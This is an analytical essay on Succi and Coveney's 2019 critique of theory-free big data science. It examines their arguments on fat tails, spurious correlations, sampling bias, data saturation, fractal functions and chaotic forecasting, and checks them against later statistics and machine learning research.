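# Sauro Succi and Peter Coveney's "Big data: the end of the scientific method?" (2019)

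## The claim that data makes theory obsolete, and the 2019 reply

Sauro Succi and Peter Coveney published the essay *Big data: the end of the scientific method?* in *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A* in February 2019. They reject the claim, then about ten years old, that scientists no longer need theories if they have enough data and algorithms good enough to find the patterns in it. Their objections come mostly from the science of complex systems, which have many interacting parts, such as turbulent fluids or financial markets. They also think machine learning has a useful future in science if researchers combine it with theory.

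Succi and Coveney both build computer simulations. Succi, a physicist at the Italian Institute of Technology in Rome and at Harvard, studies complex fluids and wrote a book on the lattice Boltzmann method, which represents a fluid as populations of particles moving between the points of a grid. Coveney, a chemist who directs the Centre for Computational Science at University College London, links models of molecules to models of whole materials or of the human body. The essay appeared in a theme issue on this kind of multiscale modelling, so its first readers had a professional stake in theory.

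In the acknowledgements to their July 2018 preprint, also titled *Big Data*, Succi and Coveney trace the paper to a lecture Succi gave at the University of Bologna and to various talks in which Coveney argued that big data needs big theory. The printed version still reads like a lecture, with a joke about Nicolas Cage's films, several appeals to C.S. Lewis, and "aficionados" as the usual word for opponents.

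"Big data" is a loose term. The plainest definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Research and Big Data* is large digital datasets that computers can analyse. Succi and Coveney use the term to mean searching such datasets for patterns with algorithms, and they include machine learning and artificial intelligence in it.

### The case for doing without theory

In June 2008 Chris Anderson, then editor-in-chief of *Wired*, published an essay called "The End of Theory: The Data Deluge Makes the Scientific Method Obsolete". With petabytes of data (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), he wrote, "correlation is enough". He argued that researchers can load the data into large computing clusters without a hypothesis about what it will show, and let statistical algorithms find patterns that science cannot. Succi and Coveney quote him as writing that "correlation replaces causation".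 He actually wrote "supersedes", and their quotation joins sentences that were separate in his essay, but it keeps his meaning.

Google researchers Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira made a more careful case the following year in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009). The title adapts the physicist Eugene Wigner's phrase about the unreasonable effectiveness of mathematics in the natural sciences. The researchers observe that short equations work in physics but mostly don't in the sciences of human beings. An incomplete grammar of English, for example, runs to more than 1,700 pages. They argue that if language has no equivalent of Newton's laws, researchers should stop acting as if their goal were an elegant theory and use the data they have.

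Their main evidence came from speech recognition and machine translation. The successful systems of the time used language models that consisted largely of counts of how often each short sequence of words occurs in a very large body of text. In 2006 Google had released such counts for a trillion words from the web. Unlike an older collection of a million words, in which linguists had labelled the parts of speech by hand, the web text was unlabelled and full of spelling and grammatical errors, but its millionfold greater size outweighed these faults. Halevy and colleagues write that, in their experience, simple models with a lot of data invariably beat elaborate models with less. They also cite a program by James Hays and Alexei Efros that removes an unwanted object from a photograph and fills the hole with a piece of another photograph. The program gave poor results when it had thousands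 of photographs to draw on, but the same algorithm did well with millions.

They argue that this should work because people care to make only a finite number of distinctions, even though the number of possible sentences is infinite and the number of possible photographs is astronomically large. A collection of a billion or so examples therefore nearly covers the cases that matter, and the system needs no general rule for the rest. The argument requires that people produce examples in bulk in the course of ordinary life, as translators and captioners do, and that the next case resemble one already in the collection. An engineer predicting how an untried alloy will behave can't rely on either condition.

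Neither Anderson nor the Google researchers went as far as critics usually claim. Anderson had quoted Norvig as saying that "increasingly you can succeed without" models. In *All we want are the facts, ma'am*, Norvig replies that he never said this, disagrees with it, and had told the magazine's fact-checkers what he did say. He adds that when he asked Anderson about the article that summer, Anderson answered, "I was going for a reaction." Norvig thinks that all use of data presupposes some theory. If a coin lands heads 513 times in 1,000, forecasting that it will land heads about half the time assumes that the future will resemble the past and that the price of gold does not affect the coin. A spelling corrector that learns from data still needs a model in which small slips are more likely than large ones. He thinks the kind of theory has changed in messy fields, where a complicated model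 estimated from data takes the place of a short formula and the hard part is then to understand the model.

So it is unclear whether anyone held the full view that Succi and Coveney set out to refute. They quote Anderson's provocation without Norvig's account of it, and they do not discuss the Google article. Their arguments are still relevant to the moderate version, because Halevy and colleagues also rely on more data continuing to improve predictions.

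### The 2016 paper

Coveney had already attacked blind data-gathering in *Big data need big theory too* (2016), written with Edward Dougherty, a specialist in genomic systems at Texas A&M University, and Roger Highfield of the Science Museum in London. The paper is mainly about biology and medicine, and it starts with Francis Bacon, who in 1620 compared pure experimenters to ants, which only collect, and pure reasoners to spiders, which spin webs out of their own substance. Bacon wanted scientists to be like bees, which gather material and then digest it. Coveney and his colleagues contend that, by this standard, biologists who amass genomes and hope for patterns have gone back to a time before Bacon.

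Succi and Coveney list six difficulties. Many published findings are unreliable as data. Researchers need theory to decide what to collect and how to interpret it. Methods that fit past data can fail outside its range, as Google Flu Trends did when it overestimated a peak of influenza. Correlations may be spurious, and tiny errors can grow in chaotic systems. Explaining an event afterwards is also no substitute for predicting it.

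Succi and Coveney's preferred examples are the Higgs boson and the weather forecast. Physicists needed petabytes of collision data to find the Higgs, but they knew from theory what to look for. Forecasters solve the equations of fluid motion using fresh satellite measurements, rather than averaging the weather on the same date in past years. In Succi and Coveney's view, predicting one patient's response to a drug from the mean response of a thousand others is the same mistake as forecasting the weather from past averages.

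A third example, from Coveney's own career, is less one-sided. In the 1990s he used neural networks to predict, from the infrared spectra of cement powders, how long a cement slurry would take to thicken. The predictions were good enough for the method to become a commercial product, so Halevy and colleagues could fairly count it as a success. But Coveney reports that it did not help him understand the mechanism, and so did not help in designing new materials.

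Coveney and colleagues concluded that funders should move a substantial part of the money for collecting data into the search for laws of biology. They accept a theory only if it is a mathematical model and later measurements confirm its predictions. This standard is so strict that they don't consider most explanations in evolutionary biology to be modern science, a judgment many biologists would dispute.

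Succi and Coveney kept the points about spurious correlation and sensitivity to error, and reprinted the 2016 illustration of smooth and jagged mathematical landscapes. They widened the subject from biology to complex systems in general. They added arguments about how slowly uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate and about the point at which further data stop helping. They also added an attack on the commercial motives behind big data.

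### The four replies

The replies use the idea of a distribution, which gives the probability of each value a quantity can take. The most familiar is the Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, in which values far from the mean are extremely rare.

Correlation measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. To compute it, one multiplies each pair of deviations from the mean, averages the products, and divides by the typical size of the deviations in each quantity. The result ranges from 1, when the two move in perfect step, to −1, when they move in perfect opposition. Zero means that the quantities have no straight-line relation, though they may still depend on each other. For example, the height of a thrown ball depends on time, but the correlation between them over the whole flight is zero.

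A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs *x* by adjustable numbers called weights, *W*, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a fixed function *f*, so that its output is *y*ᵢ = *f*(Σⱼ *W*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ). To train the network, researchers give it examples with known answers *Y*ᵢ and compute a loss function, which measures the network's error. Succi and Coveney write it as *E*(*W*) = Σᵢ *d*(*y*ᵢ, *Y*ᵢ), where *d* measures the distance between the output and the right answer. An algorithm then repeatedly shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. One can picture the loss as a landscape, with the weights as a position on it and training as a walk downhill.

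With these terms in hand, Succi and Coveney make four replies to the enthusiasts:

1. Complex systems do not in general follow the Gaussian distribution. Their parts influence one another, extreme events are common, and averages settle down slowly even in very large datasets.
2. Where a small inaccuracy in the data can greatly change the result, no dataset is big enough.
3. Correlation is not causation, and as a dataset grows, spurious correlations multiply faster than those with a cause behind them.
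4. Too much data can be as bad as none, because in a finite system new data come to repeat the old and may end by contradicting them.

Succi and Coveney regard these conditions as normal in finance, the distribution of wealth and much of physics, so they say "there can be no excuse for ignoring them". The strength of each reply depends on mathematics that the essay mostly sketches or cites.

### Barriers to theory as well as to machine learning

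In their abstract, Succi and Coveney name nonlinearity, non-locality and "hyperdimensions" as barriers to the existing scientific method, which works through equations and models. They ask whether machine learning might help scientists get past these barriers, rather than raising them as further objections to machine learning.

A nonlinear system does not respond in proportion to its input, so a small cause can have a large effect. In a non-local system, even distant parts affect each other, as stars do through gravity, and the number of interactions to compute grows with the square of the number of parts. "Hyperdimensions" refers to the very large number of variables. An everyday quantity of matter contains roughly 6 × 10²³ particles, and it takes six numbers to describe the position and velocity of each.

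Succi and Coveney present their discussion of the three barriers as the positive part of their argument, but much of it concerns the limits of machine learning. They say that machine learning methods assume smooth relationships and so fail on the fractal ones that many nonlinear systems produce, and they see "absolutely no chance" of applying machine learning to the electronic structure of molecules. The three barriers therefore cause problems for machine learning as well as for theory.

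Succi and Coveney call machine learning an elaborate form of curve fitting, but they do not mean this as a dismissal, since they think the methods deserve "credit and respect, although certainly not awe". In the preprint they allowed it a "creative" role in major scientific problems; the published version has "constructive" instead. They reject replacing theory with machine learning, and end by proposing to combine the two.

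### Zero sales resistance

Under the heading "big data and big lies", Succi and Coveney accuse companies of presenting a commercial aim as the pursuit of knowledge. They call this aim "zero sales resistance", in effect a public that no longer resists what it is sold. Social media firms, they say, acquire people's private data in return for a dream of celebrity. They also worry about *Social Physics*, a book by Alex Pentland, who hopes to improve human behaviour through the flow of ideas and healthy social pressure. They accept that Pentland means well but fear that others will use the same methods to manipulate people for profit.

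Succi and Coveney give no measurements of the harm, which they consider "all too evident", and one of their targets is poorly chosen. They ridicule the promise of a "Master Algorithm" that would extract all the information from data and do everything people want before they ask. The phrase is the title of a book by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, but they acknowledge in a note to the preprint that the promise comes from marketing text for the Italian version.

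Succi returned to the theme in a 2022 article with the psychologists Giuseppe Riva and Brenda Wiederhold, and then alone in *Chatbots and Zero Sales Resistance* (2024), whose title phrase he credits to C.S. Lewis. He builds his case in the 2024 article on a contrast between control, the power to get a result, and insight, the understanding of why it comes about. He argues that the makers of chatbots gain control by adding ever more weights. His new complaint is about energy use. A human brain runs on 20 watts, while he cites estimates that training the next chatbots could take close to a gigawatt. Experts tell him that the vast majority of the weights in these networks are close to zero and contribute little, and he infers that understanding the networks better would save a great deal of power.

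Succi's account of manipulation in 2024 is in tension with the statistical argument he and Coveney made in 2019. They counted social and psychological systems among those whose persistent correlations keep uncertainty high. In 2024 Succi writes that steering people's sentiments requires controlling only a comparatively small number of "psychological variables", which machine learning can do easily with little or no insight, whereas in research on Alzheimer's disease correlation cannot stand in for causation. If he is right about sentiment, then finding patterns without a theory works for mass behaviour, much as Halevy and colleagues had argued it does for language.

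## Whether more data brings certainty

Succi and Coveney trace big data enthusiasts' confidence to the law of large numbers, the theorem that the average of many independent measurements approaches the true mean, if one exists.

### Fat tails

Suppose each measurement has a standard deviation σ, its typical distance from the mean. The variance is the square of this, σ². The variances of independent measurements add, so the sum of *N* measurements has variance *N*σ². Dividing the sum by *N* to get the average divides the variance by *N*², which leaves σ²/*N*. The typical error of the average is therefore σ/√*N*, and halving it takes four times as much data.

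Succi and Coveney point out that this law requires the measurements to be uncorrelated and their variance to be finite. Their sum then also approaches a Gaussian distribution, in which 4.5% of values lie more than two standard deviations from the mean and fewer than two in a billion lie more than six away.

The Lorentz distribution violates the second condition. Its density is *p*(*x*) = (*a*/π)/(*a*² + (*x* − *m*)²), where *m* is the centre and *a* the width. Far from the centre, the density falls as the inverse square of the distance, which is so slow that the variance is infinite. Succi and Coveney note that real human heights are close to Gaussian, but imagine them following a Lorentz distribution with a centre of 1.75 metres and a width of 10 centimetres. The share of people more than *k* widths above the centre would be arctan(1/*k*)/π, so about 3% of people would be taller than 2.75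 metres and 1.6% taller than 3.75 metres.

Succi and Coveney attribute fat tails to interactions between the parts of a complex system. In a fat-tailed distribution, extreme values are far more common than in a Gaussian. For example, a whiff of air off a car's windscreen disturbs the air that the next whiff meets, and in some systems an event makes its own repetition more likely. They call this explanation a heuristic and know of no rigorous proof.

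Correlation alone does not produce fat tails, however. The average of a series of Gaussian values is still Gaussian even when each value depends heavily on the one before. If neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.9 and the influence fades geometrically, it takes about 19 measurements to learn as much about the mean as one independent measurement would give, but the error still falls as 1/√*N*. The rate changes only if correlations fade very slowly. If they fall as the inverse square root of the time between measurements, the error falls as *N*^(−1/4), and halving it takes 16 times the data. Persistent correlations and outliers can therefore each slow the convergence of an average without the other, though Succi and Coveney treat them as one problem.

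Succi and Coveney also estimate how fast the error shrinks as the number of samples, *N*, grows. A moment of order *q* is the average of *x*^*q*, and it depends more on rare, extreme values as *q* increases. They write that its error is "likely to be" *N*^(−1/*q*), so for *q* = 8, halving the error would take 2⁸ = 256 times the data. They don't derive the formula, and it cannot hold in general. For *q* = 1, the mean, it gives an error of 1/*N*, which is smaller than the 1/√*N* of the law it is supposed to correct. And if *x*^*q* has a finite variance, the error of its average shrinks at the ordinary rate of 1/√*N*, though perhaps from a very large initial value.

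Coveney and Succi replaced the formula in an appendix to *The wall confronting large language models* (2025). They cut the Lorentz distribution off at 100 widths from the centre, keep the 1/√*N* law and make σ 100 times larger, so that matching the accuracy of a Gaussian process takes 10,000 times as many samples. But they get the factor of 100 by leaving out a fourth root that their own definition requires. With the root restored, σ is only about 3 times larger, and about 10 times as many samples are needed. The truncated distribution has a variance of about 63 squared widths, so estimating its centre with the ordinary mean takes about 63 times as many measurements as for a Gaussian whose standard deviation is one width.

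A better test of the argument uses the tail index α, where the probability of exceeding a large value *x* falls as *x*^(−α). If α is between 1 and 2, the mean exists but the variance is infinite. The largest of *N* draws is then roughly *N*^(1/α), which alone shifts the average by roughly *N*^(1/α)/*N*. For α = 1.5, the error therefore falls as *N*^(−1/3), and halving it takes 8 times the data. For α = 1.1, halving it takes 2,048 times the data. The Lorentz distribution has α = 1 and no mean, and the average of a million independent draws from it is exactly as uncertain as a single draw. Succi and Coveney are therefore right that some averages improve very slowly with more data, even though their formula is wrong.

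However, an analyst who suspects fat tails can often use a different statistic. The median of *N* Lorentz heights has a typical error of π*a*/(2√*N*), which is 1.6 millimetres for 10,000 people. This doesn't help someone who cares about the extremes themselves, such as an insurer, who has to pay the sum of all claims. The median claim is a poor guide to what a hurricane will cost.

### The deluge of spurious correlations

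Succi and Coveney claim that the link between correlation and causation becomes "exponentially fainter" as data grow. They base this on a proof by the computer scientist Cristian Calude and the mathematician Giuseppe Longo. *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data* (Calude and Longo, 2016) starts from Ramsey theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how large a collection must be before some pattern in it becomes unavoidable.

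In a small case, the string 01100110 contains no three equal digits at equal spacing. Adding a 0 puts zeros in positions 1, 5 and 9, and adding a 1 puts ones in positions 3, 6 and 9. Every one of the 512 possible strings of nine zeros and ones contains such a triple, including those produced by tossing a coin. Ramsey's theorem extends the idea to relations. Among any six people, three all know one another or three are all strangers. This is because each person either knows at least three of the other five or is a stranger to at least three. If one person knows three others, and any two of those three know each other, those two form a trio of acquaintances with the first person. If no two of them know each other, the three are all strangers. The other case works the same way.

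Calude and Longo conclude that any large enough database must contain an example of whatever kind of correlation a data miner defines, whatever the data are about. This is correct, but *The Biological Consequences of the Computational World* (2017), which gives an informal version of the argument, concedes that the required size is "huge". Among any six people, there must be three who all know each other or three who are all strangers. Guaranteeing such a group of four takes 18 people, and the number needed grows exponentially with the size of the group. In a network of a million people, Ramsey's theorem can't guarantee even such a group of 40. The patterns that size alone guarantees are therefore very small compared with the dataset.

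The word "exponentially" comes from a separate part of the paper, about counting strings. Calude and Longo call a correlation spurious if it appears in a randomly generated database, and they measure randomness by compression. A string has structure if a shorter program can reproduce it, as a zip file reproduces a document. There are few short programs, so fewer than one string in 2^*k* can be shortened by more than *k* digits. Among strings of 2,048 binary digits, fewer than one in 10⁸² can be shortened by 13.6%. Calude and Longo infer that the great majority of correlations are spurious.

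But the calculation gives every possible string equal weight, as coin tossing does, so it measures how often pure noise looks structured. This makes a regularity in a long record *more* trustworthy. If 2,048 digits of real data do compress by 13.6%, coin tosses would almost never produce them. The calculation does not give the proportion of true to false correlations within a particular dataset, although Coveney and Succi read it that way in 2025 and put the ratio at about 10⁻³⁹ for a string of 1,024 digits. Their reading implies that astronomers should have trusted the regularities in planetary motion less as they collected more observations.

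The definition of "spurious" is also too broad, because any finite pattern can occasionally turn up in random data, so an analyst needs to know how often. Pawliuk and Waddell (2017), in *Using Ramsey theory to measure unavoidable spurious correlations in Big Data*, used the theory to set a baseline. If all pairs in a large group are sorted into two kinds, at least about a quarter of all trios must be uniform, meaning that their three pairs are of the same kind. They applied this to 16 votes in the US Congress of 1984, counting two members as similar if their records differed on no more than a chosen number of votes. Among all 435 members, the share of uniform trios fell to 27% at one cut-off, barely above the minimum. Among Republicans alone, it never fell below 46%, which showed the party's cohesion beyond what the theorem guarantees for any group.

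### More variables or more observations

False correlations are a real problem in large datasets because there are so many variables to compare. A set of 1,000 unrelated variables contains 499,500 pairs. Under the usual 5% standard of significance, which lets through one chance result in twenty, about 25,000 of those pairs will seem related. Conversable Economist's *Sounding an Alarm on Data Mining* (2020) recounts an experiment in which the economist Gary Smith added a variable made of random numbers to a data-mining exercise. The algorithm found a strong correlation between Donald Trump's use of the word "democrat" and that variable's value five days later.

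Succi and Coveney don't distinguish between two ways a dataset can grow. Adding variables creates more pairs to test, while adding observations of the same variables shrinks the chance correlations, whose typical size is 1/√*N* for *N* observations. With 100 observations of 1,000 unrelated variables, the largest of the half a million chance correlations would be nearly 0.5, which looks like a discovery. With 10,000 observations it would be only about 0.05, and even a million unrelated variables would raise it only to about 0.07, so a real correlation of 0.2 would be easy to pick out. The correlation between Nicolas Cage's films and swimming pool drownings comes from the opposite situation, a search through a great many annual series that each cover only about a decade.

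Coveney and Highfield (2021), in *When we can trust computers (and when we can't)*, repeat that the ratio of false to true correlations rises very rapidly as datasets grow, but they also write that bigger and better-designed studies usually eliminate false correlations. Both can be true if the first claim is about adding variables and the second is about adding observations. Even when variables are added, the number of pairs grows only as the square of the number of variables. The number of possible correlations grows exponentially only if the analyst searches every combination of variables.

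Data miners normally guard against false positives by holding back part of the data, searching the rest, and testing whatever they find on the part they held back. Of the 25,000 false positives, about 1,250 would pass a second 5% test by chance, and only half of those would show an effect in the same direction as before. A stricter threshold on the second test removes nearly all of them.

Held-out data can't reveal why a correlation exists. Calude and Longo describe a survey of 56,000 students in which those who drank more had lower grades. Drinking may harm their work, weak students may drink more, or students in academic trouble may drink to forget it. Each explanation predicts the same correlation in a new sample of students, so another million records of the same kind would not show which is right. This doesn't matter for predicting a student's grades, but a university that wants to raise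 grades by restricting alcohol needs to know which explanation is right. To find out, it needs an experiment or a theory of what else affects both drinking and grades.

The test also assumes that the future will resemble the period the data came from. If students' habits or the grading rules change, a correlation that passed every check may disappear.

Correlations have been very useful even when no one knew the mechanism behind them. Calude and Longo mention that tenth-century Chinese doctors noticed that a mild smallpox infection could protect against a severe one, some nine centuries before anyone understood microbes. But the doctors also confirmed this correlation by inoculating large numbers of people.

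### How much of the population is enough

Succi and Coveney also write that reliable inference requires access to "greater than 50%" of the data. They take this from *A Trio of Inference Problems That Could Win You a Nobel Prize* (2014), where the Harvard statistician Xiao-Li Meng asked when a huge dataset that people enter by choice, or through an administrative process, estimates a population average better than a small random sample does.

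The answer depends on the correlation ρ between the quantity of interest and a person's presence in the dataset. If the dataset covers a fraction *f* of the population, the error of its average is exactly ρ × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × σ, where σ is the quantity's standard deviation in the population. Setting this equal to the typical error of a random sample shows that the dataset is as accurate as about *f*/(1 − *f*) × 1/ρ² random draws. With ρ = 0.05, data on half the population are as accurate as a random sample of 400. The 50% figure comes from this case, and it changes with ρ and the size of the random sample. In Meng's other cases, matching a random sample of 400 takes 80% of the population if ρ is 0.1 and over 99% if ρ is 0.5. Matching a random sample of 100 with ρ = 0.05 takes only a fifth of the population. In practice, the fraction needed to match a real survey is lower still, because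 some people refuse to take part and the sample is never perfectly random.

A random sample of a few hundred people gives a good estimate for a country of any size, for the same reason that a cook can judge a well-stirred pot of soup from one spoonful. Meng's result therefore does not mean that learning requires most of the data. The result is also about estimating averages in finite populations. A physicist measuring electrons samples practically none of them, which doesn't matter because electrons are all alike.

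Meng does show how little a large sample may be worth. In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (2018), Meng used the results of the 2016 US presidential election to work out how far people's willingness to report a vote for Donald Trump had distorted a large academic survey. The correlation between voting for Trump and reporting it was about −0.005, which most researchers would dismiss as zero. Yet with that correlation, the answers of 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, estimate Trump's share no better than a random sample of about 400. The usual formula would give those 2.3 million answers a margin of error of less than a tenth of a percentage point, but the actual error would be about 2.5 points. In Meng's words, "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". No one can detect the problem from the sample alone, because it contains only people who answered. Meng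 could calculate the correlation only because the election had revealed Trump's actual share.

Adding observations shrinks chance correlations, but it does not reduce bias in how people enter the data. This is a stronger argument against relying on volume alone than the one Succi and Coveney make.

### Saturation

The claim that too much data is as bad as none starts from a common picture in information science, a pyramid with data at the base and information, knowledge and wisdom above it. Succi and Coveney object to the implication that widening the base widens every layer. Finite systems reach a ceiling, they argue, and their model for this is the logistic equation from population biology:

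d*x*/d*t* = *ax* − *bx*²

Here *x* is the number of animals, *a* is the rate at which they reproduce and *b* is the strength of competition between them. While *x* is small, the first term is much larger than the second and the population grows exponentially. Growth is fastest at *x* = *a*/2*b* and stops at *x* = *a*/*b*, the capacity of the environment. If *a* is 0.1 a year and *b* is 0.0001, the population grows fastest at 500 animals, by 25 a year, and levels off at 1,000.

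Succi and Coveney concede that population growth over time "is not necessarily related" to the growth of information with data, and appeal instead to everyday experience that further data eventually add nothing. The population equation also does not support their stronger conclusion that more data can eventually reduce information, because a population that grows to its capacity stays there rather than declining.

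Succi and Coveney use turbulence as their physical example. The Reynolds number *R* measures how strongly a fluid's motion outweighs the smoothing effect of its viscosity. The number of independent quantities needed to describe a turbulent flow grows as *R*^(9/4). For a given fluid and speed, *R* is proportional to the width of the region, so the volume grows as *R*³. Information per unit of volume therefore falls as *R*^(9/4 − 3) = *R*^(−3/4). At a Reynolds number of a million, which is common in practice, this factor is about 1/30,000. Succi and Coveney "speculate, without proof" that nature in general behaves this way.

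The scaling is standard, but the diminishing returns it describes are mild. Total information still grows as the three-quarter power of the volume, so doubling the volume adds 68%. Succi and Coveney also wrongly equate volume with data. In a larger flow the smallest eddies are slightly larger too, so an experimenter can place the sensors further apart without missing anything, and each well-placed sensor contributes as much as before. Information per cubic metre declines, but that would affect only someone who kept the sensors at the old spacing.

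That leaves Succi and Coveney's worst case, in which new data contradict the old and the two "annihilate each other". A contradiction is often informative, since it may show that an instrument is faulty or that conditions have changed. An analyst who knows which data are unreliable can also give them little or no weight, and so be no worse off. Unreliable data do harm when nobody knows they are unreliable. Suppose a pollster has a random sample of 1,000 voters, with a typical error of 1.6 percentage points, and pools it with 100,000 volunteers whose answers are off by 2.5 points. The combined estimate is off by almost 2.5 points, which is worse than the random sample alone. Succi and Coveney didn't need the logistic equation for their claim, since they could have based it on Meng, whom they cite.

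Succi and Coveney anticipate the objection that better technology can keep raising the limit. They argue that without insight into a phenomenon's structure, this only postpones the problem, and data will keep generating conflicts that more data can't resolve. They give no example of a field where this has happened. In 2025 they accepted that the stage at which more data mean less information "has not yet been encountered" for language models, whose errors were still falling as the training data grew.

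## Whether machine learning can handle chaos, rough functions and many dimensions

Succi and Coveney doubt that machine learning can handle many complex systems, even when the data are plentiful and unbiased. The functions it has to learn may be too rough, tiny errors may grow too fast, and there may be too many variables.

### Two kinds of landscape

Succi and Coveney write that training is easy when the error landscape is smooth. When it is corrugated, as they expect for complex systems, small inaccuracies in the data can produce weights that fail on new examples. They illustrate this with three surfaces: a gently curved one, a fractal one with structure on every scale, and one with abrupt jumps.

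They took these pictures from the 2016 paper by Coveney and colleagues, where the position on the surface gives the input variables and the height is a property of the system under study, such as a molecule's potency as a drug. In an error landscape, by contrast, the position gives the network's weights and the height is the loss.

A function can be rough while the error landscape for learning it is smooth, and the reverse is also possible. The Weierstrass function, Σ *a*ⁿ cos(*b*ⁿπ*x*), is continuous but so jagged that it has no slope anywhere. Yet if an analyst knows the frequencies and only has to estimate the size of each cosine, the error landscape is a bowl, because the squared error is a quadratic function of those sizes. Conversely, a network that has learned a smooth function has an enormous number of equally low points in its landscape, because swapping two units in a layer, along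 with their connections, changes the weights but not the output. A layer of 100 units can be arranged in about 10¹⁵⁸ different orders.

Succi and Coveney themselves offer a reply to the objection about the landscape of the weights. They "suspect, without proof" that machine learning owes its most remarkable successes to the low points being about equally good, so that it hardly matters which one training reaches. Later evidence mostly supports this guess. Ly and Gong (2025), in *Optimization on multifractal loss landscapes*, mapped the loss around an image-recognition network during training and found fractal structure whose roughness varied from place to place. Training moved towards the smoother regions. In their mathematical model of such a landscape, the low points within one smooth basin had losses between 0.34 and 0.50, on a surface where the loss ranged from 0 to 3.2. Ly and Gong conclude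 that the landscape's complexity helps training.

*Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility* (Ly and Gong, 2025), by the same two physicists, gives some support to the worry about fragility. They trained about 500,000 networks to test whether nearly identical starting weights lead to the same result. In a network with only four weights, the starting points had to be almost 10,000 times closer to halve the chance of different outcomes. In deep networks, moving the starting points closer made practically no difference, and the networks learned different functions as well as different weights. This makes training hard to reproduce, but it isn't the failure that Succi and Coveney predicted. Two networks can learn different functions and still be equally accurate on average, though a doctor would care if they disagreed about a particular patient.

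### Overfitting and the elephant

Succi and Coveney also warn about overfitting. They recall that Enrico Fermi once asked Freeman Dyson how many parameters he had used in a calculation. When Dyson said four, Fermi replied that John von Neumann used to say he could "fit an elephant" with four, and make it wiggle its trunk with a fifth. Dyson was working from a physical theory of how particles called mesons scatter off protons, so Fermi's criticism applies to flexible theories as well as to data mining.

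Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, found that as a model gains parameters, its error on new data can fall, rise and then fall again, a pattern they named double descent. Textbooks teach only the first fall and the rise, which happens because the model starts to fit noise, so their account is a poor guide to large networks. In one experiment, a model learned to classify 10,000 images of handwritten digits by adding up random wave-like functions. With 10,000 functions, just enough to fit every example exactly, it had no predictive ability. With many more, it did better than the best of the smaller models.

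At the threshold, the model has to bend sharply to pass through every point. Beyond it, many combinations of coefficients fit the data perfectly, and the training method picks the one with the smallest coefficients, which tends to be the smoothest. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, reproduces the benefit with a polynomial of order 150, far more flexible than the models in von Neumann's joke, by penalising the higher powers of *x* more heavily than the lower ones. Given points on a straight line, the polynomial fits a straight line, although it can also fit pure noise exactly.

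The number of parameters therefore matters less than which solutions the method tends to produce. Overfitting can still do harm. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) distinguishes benign overfitting from "tempered" overfitting, in which the model is roughly right everywhere but fitting the noise has made it clearly worse. A bias toward smooth solutions is also a disadvantage when the true function is rough.

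### Fractals and drug molecules

Succi and Coveney say that fractal relationships make machine learning "nugatory from the outset", because nearly all its algorithms assume smoothness. Coveney and Highfield (2026), in *AI needs physics more than physics needs AI*, repeat the point about smoothness. It is wrong about what networks can represent. The most common unit in modern networks outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so its graph has a sharp corner. Two such units can turn a straight line into a tooth that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back. Each further layer of two units doubles the number of teeth, so 20 layers, with 40 units in total, make more than half a million. *The universal approximation power of finite-width deep ReLU networks* (2018) shows that deep networks can approximate the Weierstrass function with similar efficiency, with an error that falls exponentially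 as the network grows. Daubechies, DeVore and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Approximation of Refinable Functions*, extended the result to another class of rough functions.

Training may not find these weights, however. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?*, studied a family of fractal patterns that a deep network can represent perfectly. They proved that training by gradient descent is likely to fail if most of the examples depend on the finest details. The 2016 paper made a related point about data when it noted that measuring the height of a golf course at random places is unlikely to reveal the holes.

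Drug discovery provides a real example, which Coveney and colleagues had already raised in 2016. Changing a single atom in a molecule can alter how strongly it binds to its target by a factor of up to a thousand, according to *How effective are contrastive learning-based approaches for activity-cliff prediction?*. Chemists call such jumps activity cliffs. In *Exposing the Limitations of Molecular Machine Learning with Activity Cliffs*, van Tilborg, Alenicheva and Grisoni (2022) tested 24 methods on 30 targets, and all the methods struggled. Kim, Baek and colleagues (2025) identified one reason in *GraphCliff*. Networks that read a molecule as a graph of atoms give similar molecules almost the same internal representation, even when their potencies differ.

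More data have helped with only part of the problem. Cuccarese (2026), in *Predicting Activity Cliffs for Autonomous Medicinal Chemistry*, used 25 million pairs of closely related molecules to predict where on a molecule a small change would have a disproportionate effect. The model ranked the most sensitive position first 53% of the time, compared with 27% by chance. But it could not identify which change to make. Its ranking of the possible changes correlated at only 0.27 with the true ranking, and at −0.31 for molecules with an unfamiliar core. This result is the best evidence for Succi and Coveney's claim about rough functions, although it covers only a particular set of methods and inputs.

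### The forecast horizon

In a chaotic system, a small error δ₀ in the starting state grows on average as δ₀*e*^(λ*t*), where λ is the Lyapunov exponent. A forecast is useful until the error reaches some tolerance Δ. Setting the two equal gives the horizon:

*T* = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

The factor 1/λ is the Lyapunov time. *Prediction of chaotic dynamics from data* (2026) explains that an error grows by a factor of about 2.7 in this time. If the tolerance is a thousand times the initial error, the forecast lasts ln 1,000 = 6.9 Lyapunov times. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more accurately only extends the forecast to 13.8 Lyapunov times.

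Turbulence can be worse, because small eddies turn over faster than large ones. The turnover time grows roughly as the two-thirds power of an eddy's size, so an error takes only 63% as long to spread through eddies half as large. Each time observers halve the smallest scale they can measure, they therefore add only 63% as much forecast time as the previous halving did. However fine the measurements become, the total gain can't exceed about 2.7 times the first one. For such systems, Succi and Coveney are literally right that no data are big enough.

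But this limit also applies to a forecaster who knows the exact equations, so it isn't a reason to prefer theory to data. A learned model has additional error because it copies the dynamics imperfectly, and more training data can reduce that error.

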